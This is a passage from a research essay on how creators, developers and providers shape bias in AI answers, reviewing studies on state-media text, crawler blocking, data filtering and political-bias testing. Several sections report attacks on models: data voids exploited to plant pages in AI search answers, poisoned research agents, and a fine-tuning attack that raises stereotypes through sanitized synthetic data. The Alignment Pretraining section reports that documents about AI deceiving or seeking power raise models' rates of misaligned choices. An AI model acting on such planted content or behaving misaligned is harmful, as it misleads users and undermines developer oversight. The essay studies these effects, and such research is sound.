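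Only in the third of the six studies did the researchers change the training text, and it is the best evidence here for premise 1. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model trained on very little Chinese, with one of three kinds of text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or general Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same English post-training and asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

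After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also raised the figure, but less. The unscripted news covered similar events, so subject matter alone can't explain the difference. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 general web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

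The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The experiment also added the scripted articles at the end of Llama 2's pretraining, when new text tends to have the most effect, whereas a commercial model's training data mixes them with everything else. The experiment shows that this kind of text can change a model's answers, but the researchers could study only indirectly how much it has changed those of ChatGPT or Claude.

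Their fourth study did so by comparing languages. A model answering in Chinese draws more on Chinese training text, so if state media have influenced it, its Chinese answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government than its English ones. The researchers put questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers to hide the original language, and asked nine research assistants to choose the more favourable one. The assistants chose the Chinese answer 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for other questions. With language models as judges, the share for questions about China ranged from 68.8 percent with Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent with Claude Opus.

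In the fifth study the researchers replaced their own questions with 822 prompts that users had typed into ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again favoured the government more in Chinese. The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its language. Where the press is less free, the models tended to describe the country's government and leaders more favourably in the national language than in English. For the countries with the freest press there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction.

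None of the three language comparisons can separate the effect of government scripts from everything else that differs between languages. Chinese authors may write more warmly about China out of patriotism or caution, without copying anything, and censors remove critical pages that would have balanced the rest. Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is decisive but argue that media control best explains all six. That seems reasonable, although the evidence supports a broad claim about controlled media more firmly than a narrow one about scripted articles. Most of the models they tested are now two or three years old, but their project page includes replications of the memorisation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country study with newer models.

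The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o. DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99 percent of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. Both developers could draw on the same Chinese web, so a gap that large is probably due in large part to how they used that text and the rules they work under, not only to the text itself.

The Chinese case also complicates premise 2, because a government can force creators to adopt a bias even if nobody can force them to avoid bias. Chinese newspapers, including commercial ones, printed the scripted articles because the central government told them to.

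### State media across 114 languages

China publishes a great deal of state-coordinated text, but it is diluted by a great deal of other Chinese text. In smaller languages the balance can be very different. In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues released a dataset of 118 million state media articles with their paper *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They extracted the articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training corpora, and about half are repeats from successive crawls. The researchers defined state media broadly, including editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets under government control.

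State media supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages. More than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages come from controlled outlets. State media also supply 7.7 percent of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, but all of these come from independent broadcasters. A high share is therefore not in itself a sign of slant, but it does give a few organisations unusual influence over the text a model is trained on in that language.

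The figure for Chinese is 0.2 percent, far below the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora and different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on state media's own websites, so they missed copies on other sites, whereas Waight and colleagues looked for the wording wherever it appeared.

In English, state media have never made up more than about 0.6 percent of a crawl. But the share of those pages published by outlets classified as controlled rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Part of this rise comes from the labels, because Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. The American agency that runs Voice of America, for example, was classified as independent until 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises steeply, from 33 to 82 percent.

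The controlled outlets' share rose in two jumps. In 2016 the number of pages from these outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent ones held steady. In late 2024 the number of pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of what it had been, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this second jump to publishers blocking crawlers. Most of the controlled outlets' gain in share at that point came without their publishing more.

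Li and colleagues also tested the effect of retrieving state media. They asked four models from 2024 which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and supplied articles from the claimants' state media. The models' English answers agreed less with Wikipedia than they had without retrieval in eight of the 16 settings, and agreed more in only two. Answers were more consistent across languages when the models drew on all the claimants' media than when they drew on one country's. The provider decides whether a model uses one country's media or all the claimants', so the creators' influence depends partly on the provider's design.

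### What creators withhold

Reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to disallow AI crawlers. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared the robots.txt files of the two groups, looking for rules against 63 AI crawlers and similar programs. They took both lists of sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources for accuracy and political leaning. At least one crawler was completely disallowed by 60.0 percent of the 3,179 reputable sites with a valid file, compared with 9.1 percent of the 493 misinformation sites. The average reputable site named 15.5 AI crawlers, and the average misinformation site named fewer than one.

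The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is recent. Archived robots.txt files show that 23 percent of the reputable sites disallowed an AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. Four months later, half of them did. Among misinformation sites, the share rose only from 4.6 to 9.2 percent over the whole period to May 2025.

In May 2025, 48 percent of the reputable sites in the sample disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, compared with 3 percent of the misinformation sites. If every site supplied equally many pages and CCBot obeyed every robots.txt file, those refusals alone would raise the misinformation sites' share of the pages from 13 to about 23 percent. The real effect could be smaller because developers keep old crawls, buy some newspapers' text under licence, and use quality filters that may remove some of the misinformation.

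Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested whether sites enforce the rules in their files by sending requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot. 24.8 percent of the reputable sites and 25.6 percent of the misinformation sites refused to send the page. Under the name of another Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 percent. The difference in actual access may therefore be narrower than the difference in the files. The study did not check whether crawlers obey the files or what any company trained on.

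A newspaper has every right to refuse crawlers, but its refusal also affects the AI answers other people get. Each editor's decision makes little difference alone, but together these decisions can skew the text that remains, much like the shared harms Young described.

### What creators promote

Other creators use generative engine optimization (GEO), writing or formatting web pages so that AI systems retrieve, cite or repeat them. According to *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), the researchers who coined the term found that adding citations could more than double the presence in AI answers of a page ranked fifth in the search results. This isn't wrong in itself, since a ministry that adds sources to its page on asylum figures makes the page better as well as more visible.

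A misleading page is more likely to cause trouble when the web has few or no other pages on its topic, because a system that searches the web may find little else. Such topics are called data voids, an idea Golebiewski and boyd developed for search engines. Guerra and colleagues tested the effect on AI answers with 56 data voids and one page of their own for each. Across all conditions, their page appeared in 31 percent of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. When a model used or cited the page, its answer included a warning only 26.8 percent of the time.

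A search user who sees three obscure blogs and no newspaper in the results has a hint that something is wrong, but a chatbot user can easily miss that hint in a fluent answer with a citation. Guerra and colleagues also varied the tone of the questions and found that sceptical wording helped only slightly. This fits the claim in premise 3 that chatbot users lose a safeguard that search users have. Providers could refuse to use pages that anyone can edit, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that AI research agents write worse reports without those pages.

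An honest author can also fill a data void. If a national statistics office is the first to publish on a new migration rule, AI systems everywhere may well draw their answers from its page. This is one of the few cases where a creator could reduce a slant alone, though only until other pages appear.

On busier topics, competition between creators can change the value of a high rank. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this competition with three language models. The first ranked five to ten documents for each of 20 questions in each of six domains, including news, debate and retail. A statistical model then identified the features, such as length or citation density, that distinguished the top tenth. The second language model rewrote about 29 percent of the losing documents, chosen at random, to resemble the winners. The third judged the quality of the documents, and the cycle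 ran 20 times.

At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended, weakly, to be of higher quality. By the end, this correlation had weakened in all six domains, most of all for general web questions, where it fell from 0.202 to 0.095. When Gao and colleagues had documents rewritten towards random features instead, the correlation fell much less in one of the three domains they tested and did not fall in the other two, so rewriting alone did not cause the drop. The documents did not generally get worse, and in retail they improved, but a winning style became a weaker sign of quality.

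A simulation like this cannot prove that the real web is changing in the same way. The simulated creators had more precise knowledge of what the ranking rewarded than real creators do. The ranking model also stayed the same for all 20 rounds, whereas a real provider can change its system when people start to game it. The experiment defined quality as accuracy, completeness and usefulness, so it did not measure political slant or stereotypes.

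### Why slant is easier to add than to remove

Creators have more influence over AI answers than premise 2 might suggest, but they can add content more easily than they can correct a widespread slant. A single page can supply the answer on a neglected topic, and a single government can spread its wording over millions of pages. Removing a widespread slant from the web would require thousands of authors to write differently. Each would have to do the extra work, while the benefit would go mainly to people who use somebody else's product. No regulator can make them do it, and the reputable publishers who might be most willing are now withdrawing their text.

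Those publishers could do some good by letting the crawlers back in, without changing a word of what they publish. But a newspaper that does so gives away articles it might otherwise sell, and it cannot check whether the developer kept them or filtered them out.

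## Experiments with training data: how far curation changes a model

Nobody disputes the first half of premise 4, that developers control the corpus, if "control" means only that they choose the text. Experiments with training data can test whether those choices change the answers.

### How developers filter and weight text

The cheapest way to filter training data is a blocklist, a list of words or web addresses. Software removes every document that matches an entry. The software ignores context, so a list of sexual terms removes sex education along with pornography.

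A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to score each document as a whole, for example on the probability that it is toxic. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more toxic text but also more harmless text, and only the developer knows the threshold.

Term lists and classifiers work well together. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove text on biology that might help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to extract suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The researchers could then delete the rest or pass them to a classifier trained to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing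 power as the training.

Removing duplicates can reduce a slant without anyone judging the content. For an open-weight model covering 34 European languages, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026) used software that marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before, and removes the whole document if more than half of it consists of such paragraphs. This reduces the weight of a script that many newspapers print word for word, but not the weight of an argument that a hundred columnists make in their own words.

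Sampling weights determine how often the training software draws on each kind of text. Bergmanis and colleagues had 14.2 billion tokens of Danish (a token is a word or part of a word) and used them 1.84 times on average, for a total of 26.1 billion. English, which they did not repeat, still had 15 times as many tokens. They therefore also gave the languages equal shares at the beginning and end of training.

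### Balancing left and right in Dolma 3

A developer could use sampling weights to reduce the political slant that Ceron and colleagues measured in Dolma 3, the main corpus of Olmo 3. Their sample contained 18,196 left-leaning and 10,260 right-leaning documents. To equalise the counts, web authors would have to add 7,936 right-leaning documents, one for every 60 documents in the sample. In a corpus of a billion documents, that would mean nearly 17 million new ones, all of which would have to pass the developer's filters. The developer can get the same result by sampling the existing right-leaning documents 1.77 times as often. Olmo 3's developers already repeat some pages seven times, so this would be a small adjustment.

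The example shows that a developer can change the make-up of a corpus much more easily than authors can, but not how to make the corpus neutral. The counts are unreliable. Ignoring false positives, if the classifier misses the same shares of left-leaning and right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 as it did in the two tests by Ceron and colleagues, the true left-to-right ratio is about 1.95 or 2.25, depending on the test. A weight of 1.77 would then leave a surplus of left-leaning documents.

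The left- and right-leaning documents also differ in topic. Ceron and colleagues found that both cover the federal government, climate protection and relations with China, but the left-leaning ones deal more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones more with taxation, gun laws and Christianity. Extra copies of the right-leaning documents would therefore give a model more text on American gun laws and perhaps very little on Danish migration policy, and they would not add any arguments that the corpus lacked.

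The developer could balance each topic separately, but would then have to decide the right balance for each. On a question of fact, such as whether more refugees found work, equal numbers of documents on each side could make the model less accurate. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what a corpus contains, so that others can trace a model's stances to it. They do not recommend equal balance.

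They also leave to future research whether changing the balance would change the model. The Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests that it could. But reweighting the 6 percent of Dolma 3 that has a political slant is a much milder intervention than adding thousands of articles with the same message, and the fine-tuning data used afterward would still lean heavily to the left.

### Removing knowledge and removing a slant

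O'Brien and colleagues showed how much a filter can achieve when its target is well defined. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, they deleted every pretraining document that contained enough of the suspicious terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents. They then applied either a stricter or a milder filter to the text for the last part of training.

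The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one in other subjects. On the dangerous biology, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models post-trained to suppress the knowledge.

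Retrieval undid much of the effect of filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models could use it. A chatbot that searches the web would likewise use a slanted page in its answer even if the developer had removed every copy from the training data.

It is doubtful whether a filter could remove a slant as thoroughly as it removed this knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity does not depend on precise knowledge.

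A political slant is more like a tendency than like knowledge. The details of how a virus spreads between mammals appear in a limited number of scientific papers, but an attitude to migrants can come through in a novel, a restaurant review or a joke, which few classifiers would label political. If the hypothesis is right, a developer who deleted every openly slanted article on migration would probably weaken the model's knowledge of the debate more than its stance.

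### Experiments on gender and racial stereotypes

Gender stereotypes may be easier to reduce, because many depend on words that software can find and change. The usual method adds a copy of each sentence with the gender reversed. For example, *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) pairs "the guy programmed at his computer" with a matching sentence about a woman at her computer. Men and women then appear as programmers equally often in the training data.

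Most researchers apply this to finished models, because training a new one is expensive. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) reduced the expense by using a very small model. The model's training corpus has about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child has heard by the age of 13, and contains twice as many words for males as for females. The researchers measured bias with pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotypical sentence in half of the pairs.

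The researchers first added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which made the corpus 59 percent larger. To separate the effect of balance from that of extra text, they trained a control model with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences instead. The swapped copies clearly reduced the bias, while the random duplicates reduced it only a little. Language ability dropped at first but nearly recovered with longer training.

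Trhlik and colleagues then deleted the 3.39 percent of sentences that classifiers had labelled toxic or hateful. This reduced the stereotypes significantly, while deleting as many harmless sentences did not have the same effect. Having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely instead helped surprisingly little, possibly because that model introduced its own biases. Randomly changing references to race and gender throughout the corpus worked better than gender-swapped copies, and it even improved language ability slightly.

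These experiments come closest to a direct test of whether a developer can reduce social bias by changing the corpus, and the controls make them convincing for the model tested. The disappointing studies of toxicity filters measured how models behaved under attack after safety training, while Trhlik and colleagues measured stereotypes in a model that had no such training, so the findings don't contradict each other. Their model fills in missing words and cannot hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that scores on tests like theirs correlate only weakly with bias in practical tasks. They recommend using such models to find promising methods, which researchers must then check on larger models.

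Swapping words mechanically can also create false or odd text. Danish women gained the vote in national elections in 1915, and a program that reversed the genders would add a sentence saying that Danish men did. Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026) similarly argue in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that simple swaps ignore the social context and can harm a model's command of language. They added context to the swapped sentences and discarded those rated as poor by the model they were correcting. This reduced gender bias without the usual loss of ability. Changing fewer documents also limits the damage. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes an experiment that swapped pronouns only in documents that mention particular professions.

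### How much survives post-training

Commercial chatbots go through extensive post-training, which could erase the effect of a better corpus or make it unnecessary. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, though for a different kind of behaviour. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The researchers asked whether training on such text makes a model more likely to choose "misaligned" actions, which go against the intentions of its developers and users.

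Researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text to exclude most writing about AI. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (third version) or well (fourth version). Every version then went through the same post-training. Each test question described a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

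| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After, with no system prompt | After, told "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 41% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 27% | 27% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 13% | 12% |

With no system prompt, post-training reduced the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models from 14 points to 4. The last column is a fairer comparison, because the questions before post-training all told the model that it was an AI, and there the gap is still 10 points. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, the gap fell from 18 points to 13. Post-training therefore reduced the benefit of filtering, but how much depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

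Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even late in training. Tice and colleagues took the finished unfiltered model and added the good examples in a short extra round, about the last 1 percent of its pretraining. After post-training, and with no system prompt, the model made misaligned choices 15 percent of the time. A developer who discovers a problem may therefore not have to retrain from scratch. Adding the examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

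The model that saw bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, which would also fit the poor results of toxicity filters. But when they added such examples only towards the end, the model behaved worse than the unfiltered one, even after post-training. They have no clear explanation for this, and their budget allowed only one training run for each version.

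For social bias, these results suggest that a developer might do better to add text showing equal treatment than to filter out text that doesn't, though the effect may not be as large. The invented documents closely matched many of the test questions, while fictional stories about virtuous AI systems helped far less, and general personality tests showed little change beyond a few dark traits. Documents about how AI assistants behave may also affect an assistant more directly than documents about nurses or migrants would. Adding text also doesn't always help. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to their corpus to make the models still more ignorant, but found no clear improvement over filtering alone.

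### What filters miss and what they wrongly remove

Blocklists and classifiers look for signs of bias in the text itself. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on AI-written text from which they had removed every mention of a certain group. The models' scores for stereotypes about that group still rose by 14.2 points on average, based on each model's highest score during training. The experiment was a deliberate attack during fine-tuning, so it does not show that ordinary web pages carry hidden bias in this way. It does mean that a developer who trains a model on another model's output cannot rely on reading that output to find out what the new model will learn.

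Filters can also remove harmless text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined this by running four pretraining filters and three guardrails on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Two of the filters are lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms. The makers of the C4 corpus used the list of sexual terms. The other two filters are classifiers for toxic or abusive language, including one that came with the original Dolma corpus. The guardrails are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came from academic research.

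| Share of sentences flagged | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The same four systems flagged between 66 and 99 percent of the sentences that mention Central Americans. The two toxicity classifiers flagged only 8.1 and 0.4 percent of those sentences, and the list of slurs flagged sentences that mention transgender people slightly less often than those that mention cisgender people. The choice of filter therefore strongly affects which groups lose text.

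The rates look high because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The rates show how the filters treat flagged sentences about different groups, but they don't measure how much of all the text about women or transgender people a developer would lose. The figures for Central Americans could also depend on a few repetitive websites, since a region needed only 50 sentences to be included.

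Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences flagged by the filters and 91.3 percent of those flagged by the guardrails. One sentence that the Dolma classifier flagged explains how doctors examine warts. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the share of mistakes in ordinary use may well be lower. Two students also cannot represent everyone the text describes, and they disagreed with each other about 15 percent of the sentences. Even so, sampling alone can hardly explain such a wide gap between the students' decisions and those of the filters and guardrails.

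The students kept 54 sentences partly because they express a political viewpoint. In one, the writer accuses the Democrats of using asylum as cover to bring in foreign voters. None of the pretraining filters flagged this sentence, but all three guardrails did. A developer using these filters would leave the opinion in the corpus, and a provider using one of these guardrails might then stop users from discussing it.

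These errors complicate the encouraging result from Trhlik and colleagues. Deleting toxic sentences reduced stereotypes in their model, but a developer who identifies such sentences with a crude list of sexual terms could delete much of what women and transgender people have written about their own lives. The model's answers might then be less hostile towards these groups but also less informed about them.

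### Filtering out Russian propaganda

Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde openly curated TildeOpen's corpus for political content, to keep out Russian state propaganda. They first excluded web domains listed as linked to propaganda and disinformation, including sites that Latvia's media regulator restricts. They still found Russian text with strong anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian messages in what was left. Scripted Chinese text had similarly spread beyond official sites.

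They then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words they shared. They deleted the clusters with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

The second step removes whole subjects, regardless of the author's view. It would remove an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war, or a website that supports gay teenagers in Russia, along with the propaganda if the text fell into one of those clusters. A model trained on this corpus may repeat less propaganda in Russian, but it is also trained on less Russian text that contradicts the propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues used five benchmarks that measure grammar, comprehension and knowledge, so the scores cannot show whether the filter changed the model's answers about Ukraine.

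TildeOpen is good evidence that a developer can curate its training data according to a political judgement, using little more than a list of domains and a standard program. The company also published what it did, so others can object. A developer that wanted to remove criticism of its own government could use the same program without disclosing it.

### Would a larger model need any of this?

Much of developers' filtering is meant to improve quality, and even that may matter less as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1 percent and half of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted text from other collections.

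The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filtered versions however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered sample. Models of that size even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that the same could hold for a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl pages at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. By their formula, that is more than 40 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one of their models. Developers therefore still have reason to filter for quality, though that reason may weaken as training compute grows.

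These results don't show that a large model would be unaffected by slanted text. The experiments measured prediction, and a model that predicts biased text well has learned the bias. Mohri and colleagues also suggest that larger models cope with junk because they can tell it apart from useful text, but concede that false text that looks just like good text could do harm. A slanted but well-written editorial also looks like good text. If developers abandoned quality filters, the balance of views in a corpus would depend more on what creators had published, unless developers set sampling weights to change it.

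The reversal between small and large models is also a reason for caution about every other experiment with training data. A small experiment can show that a change in the text caused a change in the model, because the researchers control everything else, but not how large the change would be in a model with hundreds of times as many parameters, or even whether it would go in the same direction. Trhlik and colleagues compared their small model with BERT, a larger one that Google released in 2018, and found that other methods of reducing bias changed the two in very similar ways, with a correlation of 0.98. That supports applying their results to BERT, but BERT is itself tiny by present standards.

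Post-training is the other large uncertainty. Tice and colleagues used examples and preference pairs but not the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, which rewards a model over many attempts at a task. More post-training might erase what remained of the filter's effect. But the researchers also cite work suggesting that behaviors learned in pretraining become harder to change as models and corpora grow.

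The leading developers could settle much of this. But O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several of them had mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much of it there was or how they judged the result. A university can afford to train models like those of Tice and colleagues, who put the cost at about $35,000 each, but it can't train two versions of a leading commercial model to find out whether a different corpus would change its answer about Denmark.

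## Experiments with answer generation: post-training, prompts and filters

Post-training, instructions and filters act after the model has learned from its corpus, and they cost much less than a new pretraining run. According to the second half of premise 4, providers also control this stage. Besides filters, Sadeddine and colleagues name three techniques: fairness-guided prompting, reconfidencing and in-context learning. They write that research on these techniques has had "a positive impact on the quality of the answer", which does not specifically mean less bias.

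### Three techniques from 2023 and 2024

Fairness-guided prompting is a way of choosing the examples in a prompt. For instance, a company that wants a model to sort news stories by topic can put a few stories and their correct topics in the prompt, followed by a new story to label. *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the accuracy of the labels varied widely with the choice of examples and even with their order.

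To find good examples, they replaced the new story with a meaningless placeholder and looked at the probability that the model gave each topic. A placeholder gives no reason to prefer any topic, so the probabilities ought to be equal. They scored each prompt by the entropy of the probabilities:

fairness = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of a topic, and the sum is over all topics. With four topics at 25 percent each, the score is 1.39, the highest possible. If one topic gets 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, it is 0.94. The better of their two search methods adds one example at a time, choosing the one that raises the score most, and stops when none raises it.

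Prompts with higher scores gave more accurate labels, and Ma and colleagues report relative improvements of over 10 percent on earlier methods. But "fairness" here means only that the model does not favour any label. They distinguish this from social bias in a footnote and suggest that the method could be extended to it. A model with a perfect score on the placeholder might still label stories about migrants as "crime" more often than otherwise identical stories about other people.

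*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) introduces reconfidencing, a method for correcting a model's stated confidence in its answers. Two of the researchers, Fabian Suchanek and Gaël Varoquaux, also wrote the survey with Sadeddine. The team asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, when each of 5,000 people was born. They measured its confidence by asking each question several times and checking whether the answers agreed. Confidence matched accuracy well overall and satisfactorily for American and French people, but very badly for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

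An average can hide this. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence, half about Americans and half about Indians. If 47 answers about Americans and 33 about Indians are correct, 80 are correct overall and the confidence looks perfect. Correcting each group separately would change the scores to 94 and 66 percent. Chen and colleagues did this for eight groups that software had formed from the model's internal representations of the questions. When Mistral-7B named the composers of songs, ordinary calibration reduced the average squared error of the confidence scores from 0.24 to 0.20, and reconfidencing reduced it to 0.19.

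This reduces a kind of bias, because a warning that an answer may be wrong becomes as reliable for Indians as for Americans. But the wrong birth date stays in the answer. The method also had no advantage on open-ended questions, such as whether Denmark's migration policy works.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples or results in its prompt. A provider could perhaps use it against bias by including examples of fair answers, but the paper that Sadeddine and colleagues cite doesn't test this. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had an early version of Claude choose repeatedly between slot machines, with a record of past winnings in the prompt. They then fitted a standard formula from psychology to its choices:

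new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

Claude's best-fitting learning rate was 0.87 when the machine it chose paid more than expected and 0.10 when that machine paid less. From an estimate of 25 cents, winning 50 cents would raise the estimate to about 47 cents, while winning nothing would lower it only to 22.5 cents. The pattern reversed for the machine Claude had not chosen, and it disappeared when the prompt said that someone else was choosing. Schubert and colleagues found this bias in in-context learning but did not find a way to use in-context learning to reduce bias.

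None of these papers shows that a provider can make answers less stereotyped or less politically slanted, and the models they tested are long out of date. The papers therefore provide little support for premise 4, though better evidence now exists.

### How providers test for political slant

Anthropic tests its models with paired prompts, which make the same request from opposing political sides. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and asking it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. A model might answer the first request with three detailed paragraphs and figures on insurance coverage, but the second with four bullet points and a reminder that many experts disagree.

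In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), another model then grades the pair. It first compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two answers, and this pair would get a low score for even-handedness. It also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views, which only the second one does, and whether the tested model refused either request. Refusals need a separate measure because a model that refused both requests would treat the two sides equally.

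Neither of the two answers has to contain a false or hostile sentence. A guardrail that checks one answer at a time would let both through, so it could not correct this kind of slant. The audit by Stranisci and colleagues found that guardrails also make mistakes.

Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics through six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt while the others had theirs, so the comparison was not quite equal. These models are about a year old. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the newer Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 respond to prompts about bias and integrity much as its earlier models did. Its 2026 tests also include election integrity and a benchmark of social stereotypes.

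Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. GPT-5, as a second grader, agreed with it on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent. Agreement between models does not prove that they are right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one answer was helpful and neutral in tone but had not done what the user asked. The two graders differed most over Llama 4.

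The scores show that a provider can sell a model that treats American liberals and conservatives about equally on such requests, but not which of the provider's decisions achieved this. Anthropic uses two main methods, a system prompt and what it calls character training. In the system prompt, it tells Claude, for example, to prefer neutral terms and avoid offering unsolicited political opinions. In character training, it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of traits, one of which is that a reader could not identify Claude as liberal or conservative. Anthropic says that the system prompt can make a substantial difference but gives no scores for Claude without it, or without the character training.

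Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, and more users trusted the result. This is direct evidence that an instruction can change how slanted an answer seems to readers, which may differ from how slanted it is.

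Instructions are also the easiest part of the system for someone else to change. Businesses that build services on Claude do not have to follow Anthropic's standards of even-handedness and can configure the model to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Claude's high scores with Anthropic's system prompt are therefore weak evidence of how even-handed a campaign group's chatbot built on the same model would be.

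### OpenAI's test and what it counts as bias

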